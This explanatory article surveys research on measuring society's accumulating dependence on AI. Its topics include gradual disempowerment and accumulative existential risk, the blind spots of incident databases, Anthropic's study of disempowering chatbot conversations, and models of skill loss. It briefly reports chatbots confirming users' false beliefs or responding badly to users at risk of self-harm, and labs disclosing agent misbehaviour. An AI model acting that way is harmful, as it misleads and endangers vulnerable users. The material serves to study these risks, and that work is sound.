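# Stock-based indicators of society's accumulating dependence on AI systems

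## Stocks, flows and the gradual loss of human influence

Stock-based indicators of dependence on AI measure how much a society has handed over to AI systems by a given date, and how much it could no longer do without them. Interest in them comes from the debate about gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture because AI gradually replaces them, without any sudden takeover. Incident databases and usage statistics count events over a period. If people lose influence through thousands of small, individually sensible acts of delegation, no single event might look alarming, and the accumulated total may be more useful to track.

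### Stocks and flows

The terms "stock" and "flow" come from accounting and from system dynamics, which models social and physical systems through the quantities that build up in them. A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment and carries over to the next, while a flow is a quantity counted over a period. Their units usually distinguish them. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) gives examples of stocks measured in litres, dollars or people, and flows measured in litres per second, dollars per month or people per minute.

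National statisticians keep the two apart as a matter of routine, and also insist on joining them up. The United Nations' *Overview of the integrated framework*, a draft chapter of the international standard for national accounts, uses the sale of a loaf of bread. The sale is a flow, but it leaves the baker with less bread and more money than before, so a full description has to cover what each party held on either side of the transaction. In general:

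**stock next period = present stock + additions − removals**

An administration that starts with no decisions made by AI might hand over 50 types of decision each month (such as which tax returns to audit or whom to grant a parking permit) and take back 10. The stock of decision types handled by AI would then grow by 40 a month, reaching 960 after 24 months. An official who tracked only the monthly figures could truthfully report no change, because they would be 50 and 10 every month.

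If the administration then halves its additions to 25 a month, the stock still grows by 15 a month and reaches 1,140 a year later, even though a chart of new delegations shows a sharp drop. If removals stay at 10 a month, the stock levels off only when additions also fall to 10. It shrinks only when removals exceed additions.

People often misjudge how a stock responds to its flows, even though the arithmetic is simple. Cronin and colleagues showed 173 MIT graduate students, all of whom had studied calculus, a graph of the people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. About 95 per cent correctly picked the minute when most people entered and the minute when most left. Only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, which is where the two curves cross, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. Nearly three in ten chose the minute of greatest net inflow as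 the fullest. The error persisted in later experiments with simpler displays, familiar settings and incentives. The researchers attribute it to a "correlation heuristic", the assumption that a stock moves the way its flows move. Their standard public example is government debt, which keeps rising while the deficit shrinks and falls only when the government runs a surplus. It would be the same mistake to infer from a fall in new AI deployments that reliance on AI is falling.

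Stocks also give a system inertia. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (2023) describes accumulation as the source of delay and path dependence, since what a system can do next depends on what has already accumulated. If the administration froze all new delegation tomorrow, the existing 960 would remain. Every feedback loop in a system dynamics model must also pass through at least one stock, which matters because arguments about disempowerment are largely about feedback.

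Common AI statistics measure use rather than accumulated dependence. Queries per month are a flow. The share of firms using AI is stock-like, because it is a level at a given date, but it counts users. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, cites a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which around three quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI. A supervisor cannot tell from that figure how many of them could stop. Shelby describes two firms that an adoption survey would count equally. One runs an AI assistant for customer queries and keeps a staffed contact centre that can absorb the calls. Shelby classes the assistant as "degradable", because the service can revert to a reduced or manual path. The other firm has replaced its rules engine for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and scrapped the old engine. Shelby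 classes that model as "irreducible", because no workable fallback remains.

### What dependence means

Dependence is the size of the loss that would follow if an AI system disappeared and people had to use the best fallback available to them. For a single task:

**dependence = performance with the AI system − performance with the best fallback**

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, a founding paper in the sociology of power, Emerson (1962) defined one party's dependence on another as increasing with how much it cares about the goals the other controls, and decreasing with how available those goals are elsewhere. An assessment of dependence should also include the cost of the alternatives. A hospital may care a lot about its scheduling software but not depend on it much, if clerks could take over the same afternoon at modest expense.

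A hypothetical case shows why dependence needs its own measure. An office used to clear 800 benefit claims a week by hand and now clears 1,000 with AI, a gain of 200. As long as staff could return to the old method the next morning, losing the AI would also reduce output by 200 claims a week, so dependence is 200. Five years later, the experienced caseworkers have retired, and the remaining staff could clear only 300 claims a week without AI. The office's use of the system and its gain over the old method are unchanged, but its dependence has risen to 700.

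Heavy use of AI alone is weak evidence of dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations on Anthropic's chatbot Claude.ai, grades reliance by how the user copes without the system. At the lowest level, AI is one tool among many and the user functions normally when it is unavailable. At a higher level, the user takes many problems to AI and has difficulty functioning without it.

Trust is also a poor guide to dependence, because people often act against their attitudes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists some reasons for this, including saving time and reducing workload, and describes the relation between trust and reliance as non-linear. Dependence can be a problem even when the system deserves trust. Shelby's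 central point is that an accurate, fair and well-documented AI system can also be a single dependency that a firm has no rehearsed way to replace.

Some researchers use the word "dependence" more loosely. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners and found mostly what it calls functional dependence, in which language models had become part of the daily routine because they made people faster. The paper does not treat this as a problem in itself, and distinguishes it from overreliance (trust beyond what the system can do) and from addiction. Functional dependence in this sense is close to habitual use, and does not measure how much these practitioners would lose if the tools vanished, which is the quantity at issue here.

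Withdrawal experiments come closer to measuring dependence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports trials by Liu and colleagues in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fractions, they then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, against 73 per cent for people who never had an assistant. Strictly, dependence is the difference between the participants' own results with and without the assistant. The 16-point gap instead shows that using the assistant had weakened their ability to solve problems without it, which is arguably more worrying. The same comparison works for an organisation such as a tax office, although its work is very different from solving fraction problems.

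### The gradual disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the case for treating dependence on AI differently from dependence on other tools. A society that could not feed itself without tractors is not usually thought to have lost control to them. Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well.

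People influence institutions partly through deliberate steering, when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on a less visible source of influence, which is that these institutions could not run without human labour and thought. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century and consumer spending around 70 per cent, so the economy has mostly consisted of people producing things for other people. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies had a limit, because a culture that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

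If AI systems do the work, this tie weakens. The nearest historical comparison is the rentier state, which lives off oil or similar income, so it needs its taxpayers less and can listen to them less. In Emerson's more general theory, one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it, so citizens lose power over a government that needs them less. Replacing people with AI therefore makes institutions depend less on people and, as human fallbacks decay, makes everyone depend more on the AI systems.

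Kulveit and colleagues point first to competition to explain why people would let their influence decline. A firm or state that keeps humans in every decision may lose to one that does not. Expectations speed up the decline, because firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon have, which makes it more likely that machines will replace people. Influence in one domain also brings influence in others. For example, companies that profit from automation can use the money to shape policy and public opinion.

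Remedies may backfire in a similar way. If the state supports citizens out of AI profits, it restores their incomes but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

Human influence can decline even while every AI system follows its instructions, so tests of individual systems could all find nothing wrong. Rising prosperity would not rule out a decline either. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. GDP, which is a flow, would look excellent in the relative case, so Kulveit and colleagues want metrics of human influence itself.

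The argument is conditional, and its evidence is mostly analogy. Nobody has observed a modern state that can do without human labour altogether. The authors acknowledge this when they remark that the implicit tie is hard to notice because it has never been absent. Oil states suggest the direction of the effect but give little indication of its size, because they still recruit human soldiers and civil servants.

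### Decisive and accumulative risk

Like Kulveit and colleagues, other researchers have looked beyond a sudden takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically the work of a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, each with its own pathway to harm.

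Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative path to the build-up of greenhouse gases and of nuclear weapons, both of which are stocks. The concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere matters much more than any single emission, and it keeps rising after emissions start to fall, for as long as they exceed what natural processes remove.

Kasirzadeh's account still ends in a collapse, triggered by a shock that a healthier society would have survived. Gradual disempowerment needs no such shock and could end in a quiet, well-run world that people no longer control. An indicator for the accumulative hypothesis would have to track how large a shock society can still absorb, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

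Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to both accounts. He argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse and show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although conflict, organised resistance and changes of heart have redirected technologies before. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, but it does less to weaken the case for measuring stocks, because the update rule can represent resistance as lower additions or higher removals. Suppose a public backlash pushed the administration in the earlier example to take back 60 types of decision a month while it kept handing over 50. The stock of 960 would start to fall at once, by 10 a month, and would take eight years to reach zero. An indicator that recorded only new delegations would stay at 50 a month and not show the decline.

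The number 960 also doesn't show how much influence people have lost. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A ministry that could take back all 960 types of decision within a month has given up far less than one that could take back none. A count of what AI does should therefore be reported alongside measures of what people could still do and who controls the systems.

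Three stocks could indicate how much a society has come to depend on AI systems. Delegated authority is the decision-making power that people have given to AI systems, in law or in practice. Unaided skill is how well people and organisations perform a task without AI, and it declines when practitioners fall out of practice or newcomers never learn. Concentrated infrastructure is the chips, data centres and models that a few suppliers control and many users rely on at the same time.

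## Why few incidents and steady usage can hide growing dependence

Incident counts and usage figures can both stay flat, or even improve, while people hand over more authority to AI systems and lose the skills to take it back. This is partly because reporting is patchy, which better reporting would fix. It is also because incident counts cover only failures, and people may come to depend most heavily on systems that rarely fail.

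### What incident databases record

Two public collections supply many of the published incident counts. Volunteers send news articles, legal filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, where human editors sort them into incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the monitor's source as a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the incidents, along with "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

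Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the volunteer database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also held 5,312 hazards. Much of the gap comes from differences in method, since the two probably draw on overlapping news sources. The monitor can count an event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart, and it includes general articles about a type of harm. When the researchers searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. In the volunteer database, 123 named contributors sent in 84 per cent of all submissions, so the count depends on what those people happen to read.

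An event has to pass six filters before it enters either collection. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Losses multiply across the stages, so if half of events passed each filter, only one in 64 would be included. Mengesha and colleagues judge that sudden, dramatic harm to an identifiable English speaker has the best chance of being included, and that slow, diffuse harm has the worst.

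Incident databases would usually miss growing dependence, because a caseworker doesn't forget how to assess a claim on any particular day. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists dependency formation among harms that "rarely produce a discrete reportable event". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, also reports that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

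These biases matter more because media attention changes over time. An editor at the AI Incident Database told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer press scrutiny. The OECD notes that incidents seem to attract more coverage than before but make up a smaller share of all AI news. Aviation has a longer record, and *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became rarer.

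*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, suggests that journalists probably cover fewer failures as AI becomes routine, and that this effect now outweighs the extra publicity AI attracts. If so, a falling count of reported incidents could partly result from dependence, because a tool's failures stop being news once everybody uses it.

Incident counts also depend on how and when they are compiled. OECD's *Event Registry data* page says that the OECD changed its incident monitor's method in November 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the volunteer database keeps adding incidents to past years, so a recent year can show fewer incidents now than it will later.

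Mandatory reporting will fill only some of these gaps. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's rules cover serious incidents with high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models, but don't require authorities to publish the reports together. California's law applies to a handful of frontier developers and to very severe events. Neither law treats an organisation's inability to work without its AI system as a reportable incident.

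### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of incidents would be hard to interpret without knowing how often something could have gone wrong. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a doubling of reported harms might mean that systems fail twice as often, that reporting or detection has improved, or simply that deployment has doubled. To tell these apart, analysts need a rate:

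**incident rate = recorded harms ÷ opportunities for harm**

Self-driving car incidents have an obvious denominator in miles driven, but hiring has no equivalent. Nobody counts the hiring decisions that AI shapes, although Santoro cites an estimate that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. Hospitals could divide the same number of harms by AI outputs, by AI recommendations that a clinician responded to, or by patient visits in which an AI system was running. Suppose ten patients come to harm in a year with a million outputs, 50,000 such recommendations and 10,000 such visits. The rate is then one in 100,000 outputs, one in 5,000 recommendations or one in 1,000 visits.

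California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year, which provides better data for checking an incident database. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while the state received at least one collision report every month. The counts probably differ partly because the database also includes crashes in other states and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Incidents per million miles seemed to fall while the raw count stayed flat, but the decline was small enough to be chance.

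There are no official data on how often chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek support, so Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the rate. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of user numbers, they put the relevant conversations at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and the bad responses at about 2.4 million and 4 million. Bad responses rose by two thirds, while the share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60 to 33 per cent. The levels are probably too high, because OpenAI measured bad responses in deliberately challenging conversations and the researchers applied its percentages to all relevant conversations, on every company's chatbot. The direction is more credible, although their uncertainty model gave only a 59 per cent probability that use was rising while harm per use was not.

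Even a reliable incident rate would not measure dependence. In the chatbot example, the falling rate is good news about safety, and the tripling of conversations suggests that many more people now turn to chatbots in a crisis. Neither figure shows whom they could turn to if the chatbots disappeared. A falling rate can even encourage dependence, because an organisation has less reason to pay for a fallback it never uses. Shelby's firm with no fallback for its payment monitoring could go years without an incident.

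### Company disclosures and usage data

AI companies can observe far more than journalists can, and some publish accounts of how people misuse their systems or how their agents misbehave. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision.) The number of cases they report depends heavily on how hard they look. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic in an index of AI incidents, but warns that the number disclosed reflects investment in detection and that the criteria for detecting and reporting a case may change. A company that doubles the staff who review agents' logs will probably disclose more misbehaviour, even if the agents behave as before.

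Voluntary disclosure has also been limited. The AI Incident Database began collecting official responses from developers and deployers, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the database had recorded very few. Even a full account of what agents did wrong would not show how much work people now leave to them. Measuring that requires separate data on agents' autonomy.

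Anthropic acknowledges that AI labs often publish analyses of their own questions about usage rather than those of outside researchers, and that public collections of conversations are skewed towards casual use. It has let three outside institutions design and run studies on its own data. This improves access, but a more basic problem is that usage has a ceiling, and dependence may keep growing long after usage reaches it. The benefits office in the earlier example already put every claim through its AI system, so its usage stayed level while its dependence more than tripled.

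### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

The content of conversations can reveal more than their number. *Who's in Charge?*, which Anthropic published with outside researchers in January 2026, is the first large study to search real conversations for signs that AI might be disempowering its users. It treats people as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that are not really theirs, or act against their own values. The study has a category of risk for each of these. In "reality distortion", the assistant might confirm a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them. In "value judgement distortion", a user might ask whether a partner is toxic and accept the assistant's judgement. In "action distortion", the assistant might write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

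The researchers also looked for four conditions that might make such harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, relying on it in daily life, and being personally vulnerable.

The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with negligible relevance, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest on every category from "none" to "severe". Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of individual transcripts.

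On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because grading every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. The initial screening kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations it should have kept.

Anthropic's own summary of the study gives these rates for the severe level:

| Category | Severe cases |
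|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Moderate or severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Even a low rate can mean many cases when usage is high. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, *Who's in Charge?* estimates about 76,000 daily cases of severe reality distortion potential.

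To study change over time, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects, but a change in who leaves feedback might. For example, if models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer failures to complain about, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback. Users also rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than average, so a company that tracked only satisfaction scores would have seen no sign of a problem.

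All these figures describe potential harm, because a single transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next. The study found signs of actual harm in far fewer conversations, about 1 in 2,000 for reality distortion and 1 in 5,500 for action distortion. These rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so.

The study also did not follow users across conversations, so it cannot show what has accumulated. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2,500 would mean 40,000 conversations with severe reliance each day. These might come from the same 40,000 people every day for a year, or from 14.6 million people who each had one bad day. The flow is the same in both cases, but the number of people who can't cope without the assistant is very different.

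The study's definition of disempowerment largely excludes loss of skill. It concerns what happens to people, not what they can do, so someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars does not count as disempowered. That is reasonable for a study of personal autonomy. But the screening step also discarded purely technical conversations, and software was the most common subject on Claude.ai, at around 40 per cent of conversations. The results would therefore show little sign of a company's programmers forgetting how to work without AI.

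### How quiet periods can lower perceived risk

*Cognitive Debt*, a preliminary paper from June 2026 (Meng, 2026), builds an economic model in which a run of years without serious failures can be a danger sign. The model adapts the ideas of the economist Hyman Minsky, who studied how debts build up in the financial system. In the model, calm periods encourage people to rely on AI, much as they encouraged people to borrow in Minsky's work.

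Each person in the model has two stocks. Unaided ability, *k*, is how well they reason and check work without AI. Cognitive debt, *b*, is the build-up of work that they produced with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct themselves. In each period they choose the share of their thinking to outsource, *a*, and how much deliberate practice to do, *x*. The stocks then change as follows:

**next k = (1 − δ)k + ℓ(1 − a) + νx**

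**next b = (1 + r)b + d(a) − ρx**

Ability decays at the rate δ. People rebuild it by working unaided, which adds ℓ(1 − a), and by practising, which adds νx. Existing debt grows at the rate r, because gaps in basic knowledge make later errors harder to spot. New outsourcing adds d(a) to the debt, and practice reduces it by ρx. Without practice, more outsourcing therefore leaves a person with less ability and more debt.

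Debt does not reduce output while the AI works. In a crisis, such as an outage, a serious AI error or an audit that requires an explanation from first principles, output falls in proportion to both the debt and the severity of the crisis.

Meng tracks the ratio of total debt to total ability across society. The true probability of a crisis rises with this ratio, and also with the concentration of the AI market, because people who share a system also share its failures. People in the model can't see the ratio. They estimate risk only from the crises they live through:

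**new perceived risk = (1 − λ) × old perceived risk + λ × (1 if there was a crisis, otherwise 0)**

After every quiet period, people lower their perceived risk by the fraction λ, the learning rate. They then outsource more, which raises the ratio and therefore the true risk.

A hypothetical example shows how far perceived risk can differ from true risk. The learning rate is 0.1, and perceived risk starts at 5 per cent. The true probability of a crisis in each period is 1 − exp(−0.06 × ratio²), which has the form Meng uses, and the ratio rises evenly from 0.5 to 1 over ten periods without a crisis.

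| Quiet periods so far | Ratio of debt to ability | Perceived risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.7% | 5.8% |

At first people overestimate the risk, so for the first few periods their growing confidence makes their estimate more accurate. At about the fifth period their estimate falls below the true risk, and by the tenth the true risk is more than three times what they believe. With these numbers, the probability of ten quiet periods in a row is about 72 per cent, so such a run would not be unusual.

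The damage from a crisis grows as well. If ability stays the same while the ratio doubles, debt also doubles, so a given shock exposes twice as much debt. Since the crisis is also almost four times as likely, the expected loss from debt rises nearly eightfold.

A crisis in the next period would raise perceived risk to 11.6 per cent, above the true risk of 5.8 per cent. If the true risk stayed the same, perceived risk would fall below it again after seven more periods without a crisis. People might not even reduce their use of AI in the meantime. Meng shows that they can respond to an AI failure by using more AI if they must keep hitting the same output targets and value those targets more than recovering their skills.

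### Which of Meng's conclusions survive

Meng does not fit this theoretical model to data. The paper opens with experiments in which AI made people faster at familiar tasks and worse at unfamiliar ones, but Meng uses them only to motivate the equations and does not estimate any parameters from them. Meng leaves open whether the long-run loss of ability is large.

The claim that the ratio keeps rising depends on old debt growing on its own. Meng assumes that debt compounds faster than ability decays, and argues that otherwise natural decay could bring the ratio back down. This does not follow from the equations, in which decay reduces ability and so raises the ratio. To see the effect of debt alone, suppose ability holds steady at 80 units and outsourcing adds 4 units of debt each period. If a tenth of the old debt also fades each period, perhaps because old work goes out of use, debt settles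 at 40 and the ratio at 0.5. If old debt instead grows by a tenth each period, a debt of 40 passes 80 in the fifth period. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

Meng's proof that the ratio rises also leaves out deliberate practice, although the model allows it and enough of it would lower the ratio. Separately, the main simulation violates a condition in the paper's appendix, which requires the debt growth factor times the discount factor to be below 1 so that future debt has a finite, positive cost. The simulation uses a debt growth rate of 10 per cent and a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that people value the next period at 95 per cent of the present one, so the product is 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045. The published curves therefore illustrate the paper's argument but are not evidence for it.

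The model also assumes that AI gets worse as more people use it, because new models train on AI-written text and fewer people can catch the errors. In practice, AI systems have improved rapidly while their use has spread. Reversing the assumption strengthens the conclusion that dependence grows, since people in the model outsource more when AI is better. But it weakens the conclusion that risk rises, because better systems may also fail less often, and Meng's formula for true risk does not take quality into account. Crises might then become rarer but do more damage, as people would be less able to do the work themselves.

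Meng also multiplies the contribution of AI by the user's ability, so a person with no skill produces nothing even with excellent AI. This is hard to reconcile with people who can't program but get working software from an AI system. It also fits poorly with the idea of hidden debt. If output depends on ability in this way, lost skill reduces everyday output unless people outsource more to make up for it, and managers might notice the drop. In the benefits office, by contrast, output holds steady while the staff's unaided capacity falls. Dropping Meng's assumption therefore makes growing dependence easier to miss. Dropping it could also undermine a separate result, that the most skilled people adopt AI fastest and end up less skilled than everyone else. Meng accepts that this result fails if AI helps less skilled workers more.

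Quiet periods would lower perceived risk even without these assumptions. If the ratio stays fixed at 0.5, true risk stays at 1.5 per cent, and perceived risk still falls below it after twelve quiet periods. The error is then small, and occasional crises correct it. It becomes serious only if true risk is also rising, which requires some stock to be growing. Ordinary causes such as retirements and fewer trainees could make that stock grow without any compounding debt.

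Meng acknowledges that people who understood the whole system and could infer the ratio would not necessarily relax during a calm spell. The people in the model go wrong because they learn only from crises, which are a flow. Even an imperfect measure of the stock would give them something else to learn from.

### When flows are the better signal

The most obvious advantage of flows is that they can be measured quickly. The median deepfake incident since 2021 reached the AI Incident Database within a day, according to Abraham and colleagues, though self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days. Measuring unaided skill, by contrast, requires recruiting and testing people, which few organisations will do every month.

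A flow can also reveal a change before the stock has moved much. Suppose the administration in the earlier example has a stock of 960 types of decision and adds 100 in a month instead of 50. The flow doubles at once, but the stock reaches 1,050 instead of the expected 1,000, a difference of 5 per cent that could easily be mistaken for noise. An official who wants to catch a sudden acceleration should watch new delegations.

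Incidents also reveal how systems fail, which totals cannot show. A count of self-driving cars on the road would not have exposed the fault before one of Uber's killed someone in 2018. Abraham and colleagues report that Uber suspended all its autonomous operations after the death and that regulators in several states opened investigations. An outage can also show an organisation that its fallback does not work.

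Near misses, failures that somebody catches before they do harm, could provide many more lessons. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging them, as aviation does through confidential reporting. These logs would help estimate what share of failures cause harm, and would record how often a human was still able to catch the error.

Biased counts can still be useful if the bias is stable. A database that always misses nine incidents in ten still shows the right trend. Expert interpretation can also make the data more informative. Using only the incident database and their knowledge of the industry, Abraham and colleagues could date the arrival of Waymo's cars in California, the expansion of its rival Cruise and Cruise's later withdrawal, but they could not estimate the risk per mile from these sources.

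Which signal is better depends largely on how quickly people could undo the change. A city can switch off a faulty parking chatbot in an afternoon, so tracking complaints per thousand conversations may be enough. If it has dismissed the staff who used to answer those questions, replacing them would take longer, and it should track how many queries people could still handle. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar distinction for harms in general, recommending population surveys and data from AI providers where a harm is too common, diffuse or private for individual reports to capture.

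Bank supervisors already combine a stock with its recent movement. The credit-to-GDP gap, for instance, compares lending with its long-run trend. A supervisor of AI could start with two figures, the incident rate and the results of an occasional exercise without AI. If incidents per use fall and staff perform as well as before in the exercise, the system has probably become safer without making staff much more dependent on it. If incidents per use fall but staff do worse in each exercise, failures are becoming rarer but harder to recover from. The incident rate alone would look the same in both cases.

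## Models of skill loss, lock-in and return

A feedback loop may partly explain why some reliance on AI is hard to undo. People who delegate a task to AI practise it less, so their skill falls and delegating becomes even more attractive. In 2026, several research groups modelled this loop mathematically to find out whether people would return to working without AI if it became worse or more expensive. People who would not return are locked in, meaning that their reliance outlasts the advantage that caused it.

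*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) points out that most experiments on AI and skill cover short periods. The models' numbers are therefore illustrations, not forecasts. The models are mainly useful for showing which quantities determine the outcome and are therefore worth measuring.

### How feedback creates two outcomes

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models the simplest case, a single learner whose skill, measured from 0 to 1, grows with practice and decays without it. Under the paper's default settings, if the learner always delegates half of all tasks, skill settles at one third, whatever its starting level.

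If the learner delegates more whenever AI does better and less whenever it does worse, skill no longer settles in the middle. The learner ends up either fully skilled and not using AI, or fully reliant on it with no skill left. The outcome depends on the starting point. A beginner can become fully reliant after delegating only a little, while an expert would have to delegate heavily. Better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to full reliance.

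Huang and Vishnoi also show that AI can raise a learner's performance at first but leave it lower in the long run than it would have been without AI. The learner ends up performing at the AI's level, whereas practice would eventually have led to better performance. This result assumes that people can surpass the AI. If the AI is better than any human, relying on it lowers the learner's performance only if the AI later becomes unavailable.

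### A simulated collapse in skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, apply the same loop to a whole society. Their model follows human skill, *H*, and delegation, *D*, the share of tasks that people give to AI. Both run from 0 to 1. AI capability, *K*, is fixed. The first equation describes skill:

**change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD**

The first part is learning, which happens at the rate α and only on the share of tasks that people still do themselves, 1 − D. It is multiplied by H because people learn faster when they already know something, and by 1 − H because they learn more slowly as they approach mastery. The small number ε (0.01) lets people relearn from nothing, but very slowly. The second part is forgetting, which has the rate constant β and increases with delegation and with how much skill there is to lose.

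With the paper's baseline rates (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03), someone with a skill of 0.8 can delegate about a quarter of their work without losing skill. If they delegate half, they lose skill about 1.6 times as fast as they would gain it by delegating a tenth.

The second equation describes delegation:

**change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄**

In the first part, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The second part is social pressure, which grows with the average delegation around them, D̄, and can only increase delegation. Both parts include D(1 − D), so delegation changes slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

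As long as K is below 1, the equations have two stable states. In one, people keep their full skill and delegate nothing. In the other, they delegate everything and have no skill.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation and an AI that fails 5 per cent of the time. They repeated this 50 times for each level of AI capability:

| AI capability | Average human skill at the end |
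|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The researchers place the threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. Changing the other parameters moved it between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. They call the result an "enrichment paradox" after the finding in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations.

The threshold of 0.85 appears in the simulations but not in the equations alone. Without random variation, people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2 per cent of their tasks stay close to full skill at every AI capability below 1. The simulated people started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated 10 per cent. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to random variation that pushes individuals towards full reliance, but the lower starting skill probably contributes too. The simulations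 also use a "scope" setting, the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform, which appears in neither published equation. The 0.85 threshold therefore describes one simulated population, and a real society with different starting skills could have a different threshold or none.

The same simulations suggest that compulsory practice would reduce skill loss. At an AI capability of 0.9, average skill ended at 0.16 without a rule, 0.31 if people had to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI, and 0.53 if they had to do 40 per cent. The paper describes the 20 per cent rule as preserving 92 per cent more skill, which is correct relative to 0.16, but people under that rule still lose about 60 per cent of their starting skill of 0.8.

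AI failures have a similar effect because they also force people to practise. When the AI failed in a quarter of all periods, average skill ended at 0.35, compared with 0.13 when it never failed. The model doesn't count harm from the failures themselves, so the result supports scheduled practice rather than unreliable AI.

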